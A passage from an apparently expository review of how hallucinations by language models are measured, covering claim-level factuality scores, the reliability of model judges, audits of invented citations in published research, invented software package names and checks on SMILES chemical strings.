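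| Patients usually take metformin as tablets | Supported |
| Metformin makes the liver release less glucose | Supported |
| Metformin does this by blocking complex I | Unsupported: sources conflict |
| Complex I is an enzyme in mitochondria | Supported |
| Taken alone, metformin rarely causes low blood sugar | Supported |
| Metformin often causes diarrhoea | Supported |
| The kidneys remove metformin unchanged | Supported |
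| Doctors avoid metformin when kidney function is severely reduced | Supported |
| Long-term use of metformin can lower vitamin B12 | Supported |
| American regulators approved metformin in 1984 | Unsupported: the year was 1994 |
| A 2019 review confirmed metformin's safety | Unsupported: the claim does not identify the review |

### Turning verdicts into a score

If an answer makes *n* claims and the evidence supports *s* of them, then

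*FActScore* = *penalty* × *s*/*n*,

where the penalty is 1 for more than ten claims and exp(1 − 10/*n*) for ten or fewer. A model's score is the average over its answers, leaving out refusals. The metformin paragraph scores 9/12, or 0.75.

The penalty comes from the code that Min (2023) released and is not in the original paper. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that without it, an answer with only one claim, which is correct, would score 1. With the penalty, that answer scores about 0.0001, and an answer with five claims, all correct, scores 0.37.

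VeriScore handles short answers by measuring recall as well as precision. With *S* supported claims out of *C*,

*P* = *S*/*C*, *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), *F1@K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

and the score is 0 if *S* is 0. *K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from the tested models' answers in each subject area, which ranged from 11 to 32 in their main results. If *K* is 19, the metformin paragraph has a precision of 9/12 = 0.75, a recall of 9/19 = 0.47 and an F1 of 0.58.

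This formula can reward a model for adding claims that are more likely wrong than right. While *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*C* + *K*), here 18/31, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 9/31, or 29%, chance of being supported. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses on short questions in much the same way. Precision alone has the opposite fault, because a model can raise it by leaving out any claim that is less likely to be supported than its average claim.

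The choice of *K* also makes scores hard to compare between papers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims. If that median were 12, the metformin paragraph's F1 would rise from 0.58 to 0.75 with no change to the text. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects *K* as an estimate of how much an answer should contain, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. Separate figures are probably better for specialist work, since an expert can see both how much the model got right and how reliable it was.

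Another option is to count whole responses instead of individual claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, counts a response as unsupported if the documents contradict or fail to establish even one of its claims. The metformin paragraph would count as unsupported under this rule.

### HALoGEN

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of task, with 10,923 prompts and about 150,000 responses from 14 general-purpose models. The model should answer in six of the tasks and decline in the other three, for instance when asked about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

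Each task has its own checker. For example, a program looks up software packages in an index, while GPT-3.5 splits summaries into claims and judges them. The hallucination score is the average share of unsupported claims in the responses a model gives. A second measure, utility, also accounts for refusals. Alpaca 7B answered 72% of the requests for biographies, and on average 61% of the claims in each biography were unsupported, so its utility was 0.72 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.28. On tasks where the model should decline, utility is the share of prompts it declines.

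The table gives hallucination scores for two of the models on the six tasks that call for an answer.

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Importing software packages | 4% | 6% |
| Summarising news | 3% | 2% |
| Simplifying text | 5% | 8% |
| Writing biographies | 13% | 35% |
| Yes-or-no reasoning questions | 86% | 87% |
| Counting and listing items | 63% | 69% |

The 86% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract is poor evidence about scientific prose. It comes from questions about prime numbers, flight connections and American senators, and the checker looks only at whether the model says yes or no. The correct answer is "yes" for every prime-number question and "no" for every question in the other two sets. A model that happens to favour the correct answer can therefore do well, which may be why RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, had a rate of only 39%.

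In the task most relevant to science, models are prompted for references that support false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of these prompts, and on average a third of the titles in those replies matched nothing in the Semantic Scholar index. The summarisation results are also relevant, because specialists often ask models to condense documents. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by the better models. In 83% the model had misread the source text, and in only 17% it had added an outside fact. Giving a model the right document therefore does not prevent most errors of this kind.

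### DAHL

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for biomedicine. GPT-4 wrote exam-style questions from 2,519 research papers, and the team removed those that made sense only alongside the paper. This left 8,573 questions in 29 categories, including anaesthesia and surgery. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a version of Llama 3 8B with access to online documents classifies each claim as true or false. The DAHL score is the share of an answer's claims classified as true, averaged across all answers.

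Seo and colleagues tested only general-purpose models, all of which are now old. GPT-4o scored 0.94, and the best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 0.90. Size helped less beyond about 8 billion parameters, with Llama 3.1 scoring 0.863 at 8 billion and 0.873 at 70 billion. They chose pretrained versions of the open models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of GPT-4o's lead may come from that training.

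When asked how common a type of cyst is among newborns, one model produced what looks like the results section of a paper. The answer reported that "the authors" had reviewed 215,077 live births at one hospital, but it named no authors and never gave the rate. A judge given only the claim "The authors identified 215,077 live births" cannot tell which study to look for.

Seo and colleagues drop an answer from the average if the judge labels any of its claims "unknown". The unidentified 2019 review could therefore exclude the entire metformin paragraph, so its wrong approval date would not lower the score. This rule probably inflates the scores of models that write vague or hard-to-check statements. A fairer score would keep such answers and report the unknown claims separately.

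### Where the procedure breaks

Splitting an answer into claims can remove a condition that makes a claim true. Without the words "taken alone", the claim about low blood sugar would mislead a patient who also takes insulin. The instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) forbid splits that would damage the meaning. Those in *EvoTrustRAG* tell the model to keep dates, quantities and negation but leave out hedges. If an answer says that metformin may slow ageing, the judge could receive the claim that metformin slows ageing. Norman and colleagues do not count suitably qualified statements as hallucinations, so leaving out the hedge could change the verdict.

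Splitting too little is also a problem. *DAHL*'s splitter kept "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" as one claim, while human annotators split it into two. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a judge accepted a three-part scientific sentence with one false part, but rejected that part when it checked the three separately. Splitters can also mishandle lists. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) found that FActScore's sentence splitter broke numbered instructions into fragments such as "Select Support", which unfairly lowered the score. The same could happen with a laboratory protocol written in numbered steps.

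Even a perfect list of claims doesn't show how the claims are connected. The metformin paragraph says that doctors avoid the drug in severe kidney disease *because* the kidneys remove it, but the table has no row for that connection. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixes two people with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one person or the other, so the biography can score 100%. A model could also mix up two clinical trials of one drug, and a claim-by-claim check might well miss the error.

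Searches often find no evidence for or against a claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For 40%, at least part of the claim had no evidence either way, and the results conflicted for the remaining 2.2%. VeriScore labels all but the supported claims "unsupported", so only 16 of the 144 unsupported claims had any evidence against them. A 25% unsupported rate therefore does not mean that a quarter of the claims are false. Searching more widely helps somewhat. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that FActScore rejects some true claims because it relies on Wikipedia, and proposes checking rejected claims again with Google.

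A wider search also brings in weaker sources. VeriScore's rules give a regulator's drug label no more weight than a supplement seller's page, and a single contradictory result stops a claim from counting as supported. For specialist work, searching a fixed collection, such as drug labels and clinical guidelines, would be safer, though more claims would go unverified.

Contested findings are especially hard to check claim by claim. FActScore relies on the assumptions that a source's support for a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally and that sources do not conflict. Biographies roughly meet these conditions, but research often does not. Biochemists still disagree about how metformin acts on the liver, so the claim that it works by inhibiting complex I is neither established nor a fabrication. VeriScore would count that claim as unsupported, while a judge given only one favourable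 review would accept it. Ravichander and colleagues choose a single source of truth for each task and acknowledge that another choice could change the verdicts. Equal weighting also suits medicine poorly, because a wrong approval date counts as much as a wrong warning about kidney disease.

### How often the judges are wrong

Model judges make mistakes even when the evidence is good. Four studies compared them with people, each in a different way.

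| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Average scores for three models' biographies, using the two recommended judges | Gaps of 0.4 to 9.9 percentage points |
| Song and colleagues | Verdicts on claims with search results | F1 of 0.84 for the judge they trained |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Verdicts on 100 items from each of three tasks | Agreement of 91% for summaries, 92% for simplified text and 83% for impossible meetings |
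| Seo and colleagues | Scores for 99 biomedical answers | Correlation of 0.55 |

Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2%, but only by choosing the best judge for each model under test. One judge was within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI, a search-based system. A judge's average score can also be accurate when many of its verdicts are wrong. If it checks 100 claims, rejecting 15 supported ones and accepting 15 unsupported ones, its score is exactly right although 30 verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but it usually erred by accepting unsupported ones, which inflated the scores.

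The biomedical result is the weakest of the four. A correlation of 0.55 means the automatic scores account for only about 30% of the variation in the human scores. The human verdicts are also imperfect, since Song and colleagues' three annotators agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims they all checked, with a kappa of 0.73. Those annotators were freelancers, and Seo and colleagues do not describe their two annotators as biomedical experts, so neither result shows how well a judge would agree with a specialist.

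In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) used a model to insert errors into paragraphs from research papers published between 2018 and 2021, ranging from a changed word to a shift in the whole argument. They report that advanced language models had difficulty detecting the subtler errors.

Changing the judge can change a score by more than most improvements in a model would. In *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), three versions of the FActScore procedure gave the same GPT-4 biographies scores of 73.1, 59.9 and 50.1. Across ten models, the scores from the paper's own version still had a correlation above 0.99 with those from each of the other two, although a high correlation is easier to achieve when models range from very weak to strong, as these did. The two best models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, had similar scores and swapped ranks under one version. The procedure can separate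 a good model from a poor one, but a difference of a point or two may come from the judge.

Sampling error is another reason to distrust small differences. If a model confuses one person with another, many claims in the same answer will be wrong. *It's All Training* (2026), which still uses FActScore, therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole answers instead of individual claims. With 500 answers of 12 claims each and a score of 75%, treating all 6,000 claims as independent gives a margin of about 1.1 points either way. If the claims in each answer were either all right or all wrong, the margin would be 3.8 points.

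### Why use these tools anyway

Human checking is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and estimated that human checking of the 6,500 biographies they scored automatically would have cost $26,000. Automatic checking can be expensive too. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with commercial models, then trained smaller models to do the work. But a developer who wants to test every new version of a model can hardly hire experts each time, and an imperfect automatic judge can still reveal a large change if it is used the same way on every version.

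The tools also show an expert which claims to check first. A pharmacist could start with the three rejected claims about metformin instead of rereading all twelve. That saves time only if the judge rarely accepts false claims, so the pharmacist should also check a sample of the accepted ones.

Such a sample can correct the overall score too. Suppose experts find that the judge accepts 95% of the claims that deserve support and 40% of those that do not. If *q* is the true share of supported claims and the judge accepts 75% overall, then

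0.95*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.75,

which gives *q* = 0.64. The judge's figure was 11 points too high. The correction needs expert verdicts on a few hundred claims from the same field and the same kind of model, because a judge that does well on biographies may accept far more errors in pharmacology.

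## Checking whether a cited paper or software package exists

Anyone can look up a reference or a software package, whereas judging a claim about pharmacology takes evidence and expertise. Publishers register most papers under a permanent number called a DOI, usually through Crossref. Programmers publish packages, which are bundles of reusable code, in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A program can measure hallucination by extracting each name or number from a model's output, searching the registry for it, and calculating the share that are missing. The same approach works for CVE identifiers and ATT&CK technique numbers.

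### What a lookup can miss

The program should check that the DOI exists and that the title registered under it matches the cited title. GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of the invented references that Linardon and colleagues found in its literature reviews, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A program that checked only whether the DOI worked would accept those 21 invented references.

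A real item can also be missing from the registry. Databases of papers often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports, and a checker can't conclude anything when a server fails to respond. Web links are even harder to check because pages disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates dead links from invented ones by searching the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for evidence that a link once worked.

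A real reference with every detail correct may still not support the sentence that cites it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this error more common than invented references and harder to detect. To find it, someone has to read the cited paper, and they then face all the difficulties of judging claims against evidence.

### CiteVal

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, turn the lookup into a score called CiteVal. They asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then list references for it. They compared scientific models with their base models, and the base model had the higher CiteVal score in every pair.

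A program looks up each reference in Crossref in two ways. If the reference has a DOI, the program retrieves the title registered under it and compares that with the cited title. It also searches for the cited title and compares it with the titles of the ten best results. The reference counts as real if either method finds a title with a similarity of at least 0.9 to the cited one, where 1 means identical.

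If a model gives *n* references and the program finds *v* of them, then

*P* = *v*/*n*, *R* = min(*v*/*M*, 1), *CiteVal* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

*M*, the median number of references across all models and prompts, was 5. Suppose a model lists eight references and four are in Crossref. Its precision is 4/8 = 0.50, its recall is 4/5 = 0.80, and its CiteVal score is 0.80/1.30 = 0.62. A model's score is the average over all its prompts.

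CiteVal combines precision and recall, so its score is not a hallucination rate. A second model that lists two references, both real, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.40 and a score of 0.57, which ranks it below the first model even though the first model invented half its references. The formula has the same structure as VeriScore's, so it also rewards a model for adding doubtful items to a short list. The hallucination rate per reference is 1 − *P*, which is 50% for the first model and 0% for the second.

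The similarity threshold can also let false references through. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses the same threshold and defines similarity as 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. If a reference had the invented title "Metformin and vitamin B12 deficiency in older women: a cohort study", and a real paper had the same title with "adults" in place of "women", the six changes in 68 characters would give a similarity of 0.91. The reference would pass even though nobody had done the study in women.

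One annotator checked CiteVal's verdicts on 115 references from two of the models. CiteVal was right about 90% of them. However, 8 of the 39 references it accepted as real, about a fifth, did not exist. CiteVal ignores authors, year and journal because these often differ between a preprint and the published version. Only 6 of the 115 references had a DOI, so CiteVal relies almost entirely on its title search. The annotator also judged ten of the real references irrelevant to the concept, all of them in the arts and humanities. CiteVal gave full credit for such references.

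### Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, became interested in fabricated references after a chatbot added one to a commentary it was helping to polish. Topaz checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor caught it, according to an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz's team then audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers that cited a non-existent paper rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

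By this count, the problem grew about tenfold. Topaz's team also counted invented references per 10,000 papers, and its headline figure is the more than twelvefold rise in that rate. This increase is larger because affected papers now contain more invented references on average. In one surgical paper from 2025, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were invented.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises how the team counted fabricated references. Of 125.6 million references, the team checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. It counted a reference as fabricated if the number led to a different paper and the title was missing from four large databases. A language model screened out harmless differences such as shortened titles, and people validated the results. Topaz puts the accuracy of the process at 91%. The 91% presumably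 refers to the references the system flagged, since a 9% error rate over 97 million references would have produced almost nine million mistakes, and the team reported only 4,046 fabrications.

Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references from four collections of papers against Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and tracked the share they could not match. Some references went unmatched even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the method attributes only the increase in that share to hallucination. If the share were 1.0% in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4% of references. The method does not determine whether any particular reference is invented.

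In August 2025, the estimated excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts preprints in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated that these collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. Anything else that makes recent references harder to match would inflate this figure. However, the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44), which supports their explanation.

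The two audits found very different rates of invented references in PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have 51 references on average, so their rate of 0.27% means about one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found one for every 176 papers in early 2026, a rate 25 times lower. Much of the gap may be because Topaz's team checked only references with identifiers, which models often leave out. In the CiteVal check, they left them out of 109 of the 115 references. Zhao and colleagues' figure probably includes some real references that no database lists, so the true rate is likely between the two.

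For individual conferences, researchers can check the doubtful cases by hand. Sakai and colleagues extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at three conferences on language technology. They looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own venues, searched for the titles, and read every reference without a close match. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. These are minimum figures, because the researchers skipped other kinds of reference and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

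Hand-checking found an invented reference in only 10% of the 2,950 papers the program had flagged. The share was 5% for papers with one flagged reference, 61% for those with four, and 100% for those with nine or more. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) likewise reduced 464 candidates to 30 confirmed inventions. At the field's SIGCSE symposium, the number of confirmed inventions rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

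### When the checker is wrong

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. By then, Abu Ahmad and colleagues had cited the first version as evidence of how often models invent references.

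The original program had read the references from PDF files, where the spaces between words are often lost. It would join a DOI to the web address printed after it, search for the combined string, find nothing, and record a hallucinated identifier. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. İlter traced all 939 references that the program had labelled as phantoms, and none was a fabrication. The program had extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

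For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and recorded failed searches separately from searches that found nothing. An AI assistant helped prepare verdicts on 326 doubtful references, which İlter reviewed. Nobody else checked the verdicts. Even if every unresolved case were a fabrication, the rate would still be below 0.2%.

Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications, like the phantom *Nature* paper attributed to Cabanac. One gave the correct arXiv number of a well-known paper called Self-Refine but replaced its authors and added "with GPT-4" to its title, so looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine, because the altered titles often led the search to the wrong paper or to none.

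Tools that authors and editors can download have similar problems. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. People had verified 71 and found problems in the other 33, ranging from wrong details to untraceable papers.

| Tool | Problem references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
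| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

False positive rates like these would give an editor far more false alarms than real detections, because invented references are rare. If three in every 1,000 references are invented, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, RefChecker would probably catch all three at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 500 real references. The test covered only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one of them, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But even a tenth of that false positive rate would produce about 17 false alarms for each invented reference.

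### How conferences and journals responded

Some venues now punish a single invented reference severely. ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. An automated system flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed that none of them existed. The authors had to resubmit their papers through the normal process. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats invented references as an ethics violation and rejects the papers without review. The detection company GPTZero announced that it would screen every reference in every submission to EMNLP 2026. Organisers would examine the flagged references, and could reject the paper and bar its authors from that conference and the next.

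Others were more lenient. An outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. According to *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, the NeurIPS board's statement suggested that the board was unsure what to do about these papers.

CERN Courier (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv now suspends authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, that they failed to check a model's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes research-integrity experts who welcome the rule but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues give some support for that doubt, estimating that moderators had been missing 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions.

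Journals have not been much better at catching invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that an estimated 85% of the invented references remained. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

A few journals have retracted papers for this reason. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that in July 2026 *PNAS* withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain in which most of the dozen or so references could not be traced. The commentary's authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, a list of PubMed numbers and asked it to turn them into formatted references. An ordinary reference manager could have copied the details from the database using only those numbers.

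Severe penalties are easier to defend when a person confirms each case, as at ACL. Even then, an invented reference does not prove that the author used a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors also copy entries from Google Scholar and reference managers, which may already contain false ones. Authors are still responsible for checking their references, but a first offence of this kind does not seem enough to justify a two-year ban.

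### Invented software packages

Some of the packages that language models include in their code do not exist. An attacker could publish malicious software under one of these invented names, and a programmer who trusted the model would then install it.

Spracklen and colleagues' baseline measurement used 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

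Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer general-purpose models in April 2026. About half of the questions came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. In the paper's November 2026 version, which covers 199,840 responses, between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented. The best of the new models was therefore no better than GPT-4 Turbo. The clearest change was in the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose rate of 4.8% was in line with those of the commercial models.

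### Churilov's corrections

The three earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Churilov lowered every model's rate by about a fifth by checking the names more carefully, without rerunning any model.

The largest error arose because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program. For instance, a programmer installs the image-processing package `opencv-python` under that name but then writes `import cv2`. The earlier versions looked up import names as if they were package names, and so counted many correct programs as hallucinations. Churilov now accepts an import name if it belongs to a known package. But if the model's instructions are to install something under its import name, that name must still be in the registry, because the installer will use it.

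The old list of packages also caused errors. It predated the experiment, so any package published in between looked invented. Churilov replaced it with live searches of PyPI and npm, using two methods for each registry and repeating the searches at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all the searches agreed. Server errors and conflicting results went into a separate category.

Live searches can miss hallucinations, because a name invented in April may belong to a real package by November. This happened to 25 of the 2,282 invented names. Churilov therefore compared the date of each package with the date of the response and counted those 25 as hallucinations.

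For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and 12 were spelling variants or uncertain cases.

The corrections also shortened the list of names that all five models had invented, from 127 in the earlier versions to 104 in the November version. These shared names are the most worrying hallucinations, because one malicious package could reach users of every model. Most of the deleted entries were correct import names. Churilov also found that the earlier method gives 139 names, not 127, when applied to the stored data.

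Some errors probably remain. The list of known import names covers about 1,157 cases, so rarer names are still wrongly counted as hallucinations. The program also recognises only the most common installation commands, so it misses invented names in others. The questions have been public since January 2025, and the models may have trained on them.

### Per mention or per response

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest per response. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the per-mention rate, but it lowers the per-response rate because it counts as a response without an invented package. The last column of the table excludes refusals from Churilov's figures.

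| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Refusals | Responses with an invented package, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

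When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.4-mini falls from first place to third. Its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 in the per-response column was not statistically significant. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

A programmer deciding whether to trust a package name needs the rate per mention, while a company estimating how many bad suggestions its staff will see needs the rate per response. The company also needs the refusal rate, since a model that declines a third of ordinary programming questions is not much use. The choice of measure matters less for Claude Haiku 4.5, which rarely refuses and does well on all of them.

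### Ordinary questions and unusual ones

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found a hallucination rate close to zero on realistic programming tasks. They tested four general-purpose models and two specialised for code on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard test of practical programming, and 100 tasks about obscure or invented packages. On the BigCodeBench tasks, almost every apparent hallucination disappeared once they matched import names to package names.

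Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. The questions are a more likely reason. In Churilov's data, the rate was 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions on questions from Stack Overflow and 4.8% to 5.4% on questions written by a model. Another difference is that Hillah and colleagues counted only imports, while Churilov included installation commands. Hillah and colleagues' realistic sample is fairly small, at 1,134 programs. Even if none of them had contained an invented package, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean many cases among millions of users.

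Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, show that the wording of a request matters a great deal. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, on 300 requests and gave it a second attempt if their detector flagged a package. The model failed both times on 0% to 10% of routine tasks and on up to 73% of requests designed to tempt it into inventing something. The first version of the detector marked the model as failing on 79% of requests, partly because it mistook English words such as "and" for package names. After they fixed the extraction and added a table of 24 import names, the figure was about 30%, although the sets of requests only partly overlapped.

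A registered package may still be malicious. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had once belonged to malicious packages. A simple lookup would have accepted these names until the registries removed the packages. Hillah and colleagues therefore also check a package's age, its number of releases, and whether it names an author. In their tasks about obscure packages, these checks produced ten warnings about two packages that the lookup had passed. They do not claim that either package is malicious, and their system gives each warning a probability of only about 30%.

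Raj and Sahu use similar signals and report that half of their flagged names were already registered, mostly as poor imitations of known projects. The claim about imitations looks too strong. They check their table of import names only when a name is missing from PyPI, and at least 52 of the 90 flags on registered names were for names such as `pil` and `skimage`, which a correct program imports after installing the packages Pillow and scikit-image. Many of the supposed imitations may therefore be valid import names flagged by mistake, the error that Churilov had to correct.

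Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, used a cruder lookup for the language Go, where a package's name is usually a web address. Their hallucination rate was the number of unreachable addresses divided by the number of packages the model suggested. This method counts a private project or a temporary network fault as a hallucination. They tested Qwen models specialised for code, before and after compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. On one set of tasks, the smallest model's rate rose from 54% to 99% when they stored each of its numbers in 4 bits. Network faults could hardly explain a change of that size. In another test, however, a larger model's rate fell from 34% to 10% after the same compression, so a developer should measure the compressed version instead of relying on results for the original.

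### Restricting the model to real names

Since a registry is a finite list, software can prevent a model from writing any name outside it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model generates its answer. A language model scores every possible next token before writing one. When PackMonitor detects that the model has begun an installation command, it blocks each token that could not lead to a registered name by setting its score to minus infinity.

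Suppose a registry contained only `numpy`, `numba` and `pandas`. After writing "num", the model could continue with "py" or "ba" but not with "ber". It could end the name only after writing one of the three in full. For a real registry with hundreds of thousands of names, PackMonitor prepares the permitted sequences in advance and reuses them, so the check adds only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds to each response.

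PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for all five models tested. Other methods only lower it. In earlier work, supplying a list of relevant packages lowered the rate for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a model specialised for code, from 16.1% to 12.2%. Further training brought the rate down to 2.7% for some models but made them worse at programming. PackMonitor does not change the model, and it did not lower scores on a standard programming test.

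PackMonitor's result of zero follows from its design and covers only installation commands. The model can still import a package that does not exist. It may also choose a registered package that does the wrong job, and a later lookup will not catch this because the name is real. PackMonitor will also allow a malicious package that is in the registry unless someone has removed it from the list. A company could reduce this risk by using a list of packages that its own staff have approved. The company would need to control how the model generates text, which users of most commercial models cannot do.

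Some academic search tools apply the same principle to references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that tools such as Elicit and Consensus first retrieve real papers and then use ordinary code, not the model, to verify each reference. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invented one. In the remaining errors, the tools either copied small mistakes from the database or cited real papers for claims those papers do not support.

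## False statements about molecules and reactions

Unlike a software package, which nobody can install if it is missing from its registry, a molecule can be real even if no database lists it. Software can still check much of what a model writes about a molecule, because many facts follow from its structure. It can count the atoms, find the rings and look for particular groups of atoms without searching the literature. These checks are fast and exact, but a model can pass several of them while describing the wrong molecule.

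### SMILES and three levels of checking

Most chemical language models read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. Weininger set out its rules in the late 1980s in *SMILES, a Chemical Language and Information System*. Letters stand for atoms, and atoms written side by side share a single bond. The signs = and # mark double and triple bonds, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits show where a ring closes. Writers normally leave out hydrogen atoms, because software can work out how many each atom needs.

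Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written `CCO`. It has two carbons followed by an oxygen, which is also bonded to a hydrogen. Dimethyl ether, a flammable gas, is written `COC`, with the oxygen between the carbons. Both have the formula C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub>O, but they have different functional groups, the arrangements of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Ethanol has a hydroxyl group (OH), and dimethyl ether has an ether group.

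The first check is whether software can parse the string. RDKit, a free chemistry library, cannot read `CC(O` because the parenthesis never closes. The second check is whether the molecule is chemically possible. RDKit rejects `CO(C)C` because an uncharged oxygen cannot have three bonds. It normally runs both checks, but users can switch off the second, as Landrum (2025) demonstrates in *sanitization and file parsing*. A paper that reports a "validity" rate should therefore state which checks the rate covers. Counting bonds is a weak test of whether a molecule can exist. A chain of three oxygens passes it, but such chains are so unstable that Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed every reaction containing one from *FREA*, a benchmark of proposed reactions.

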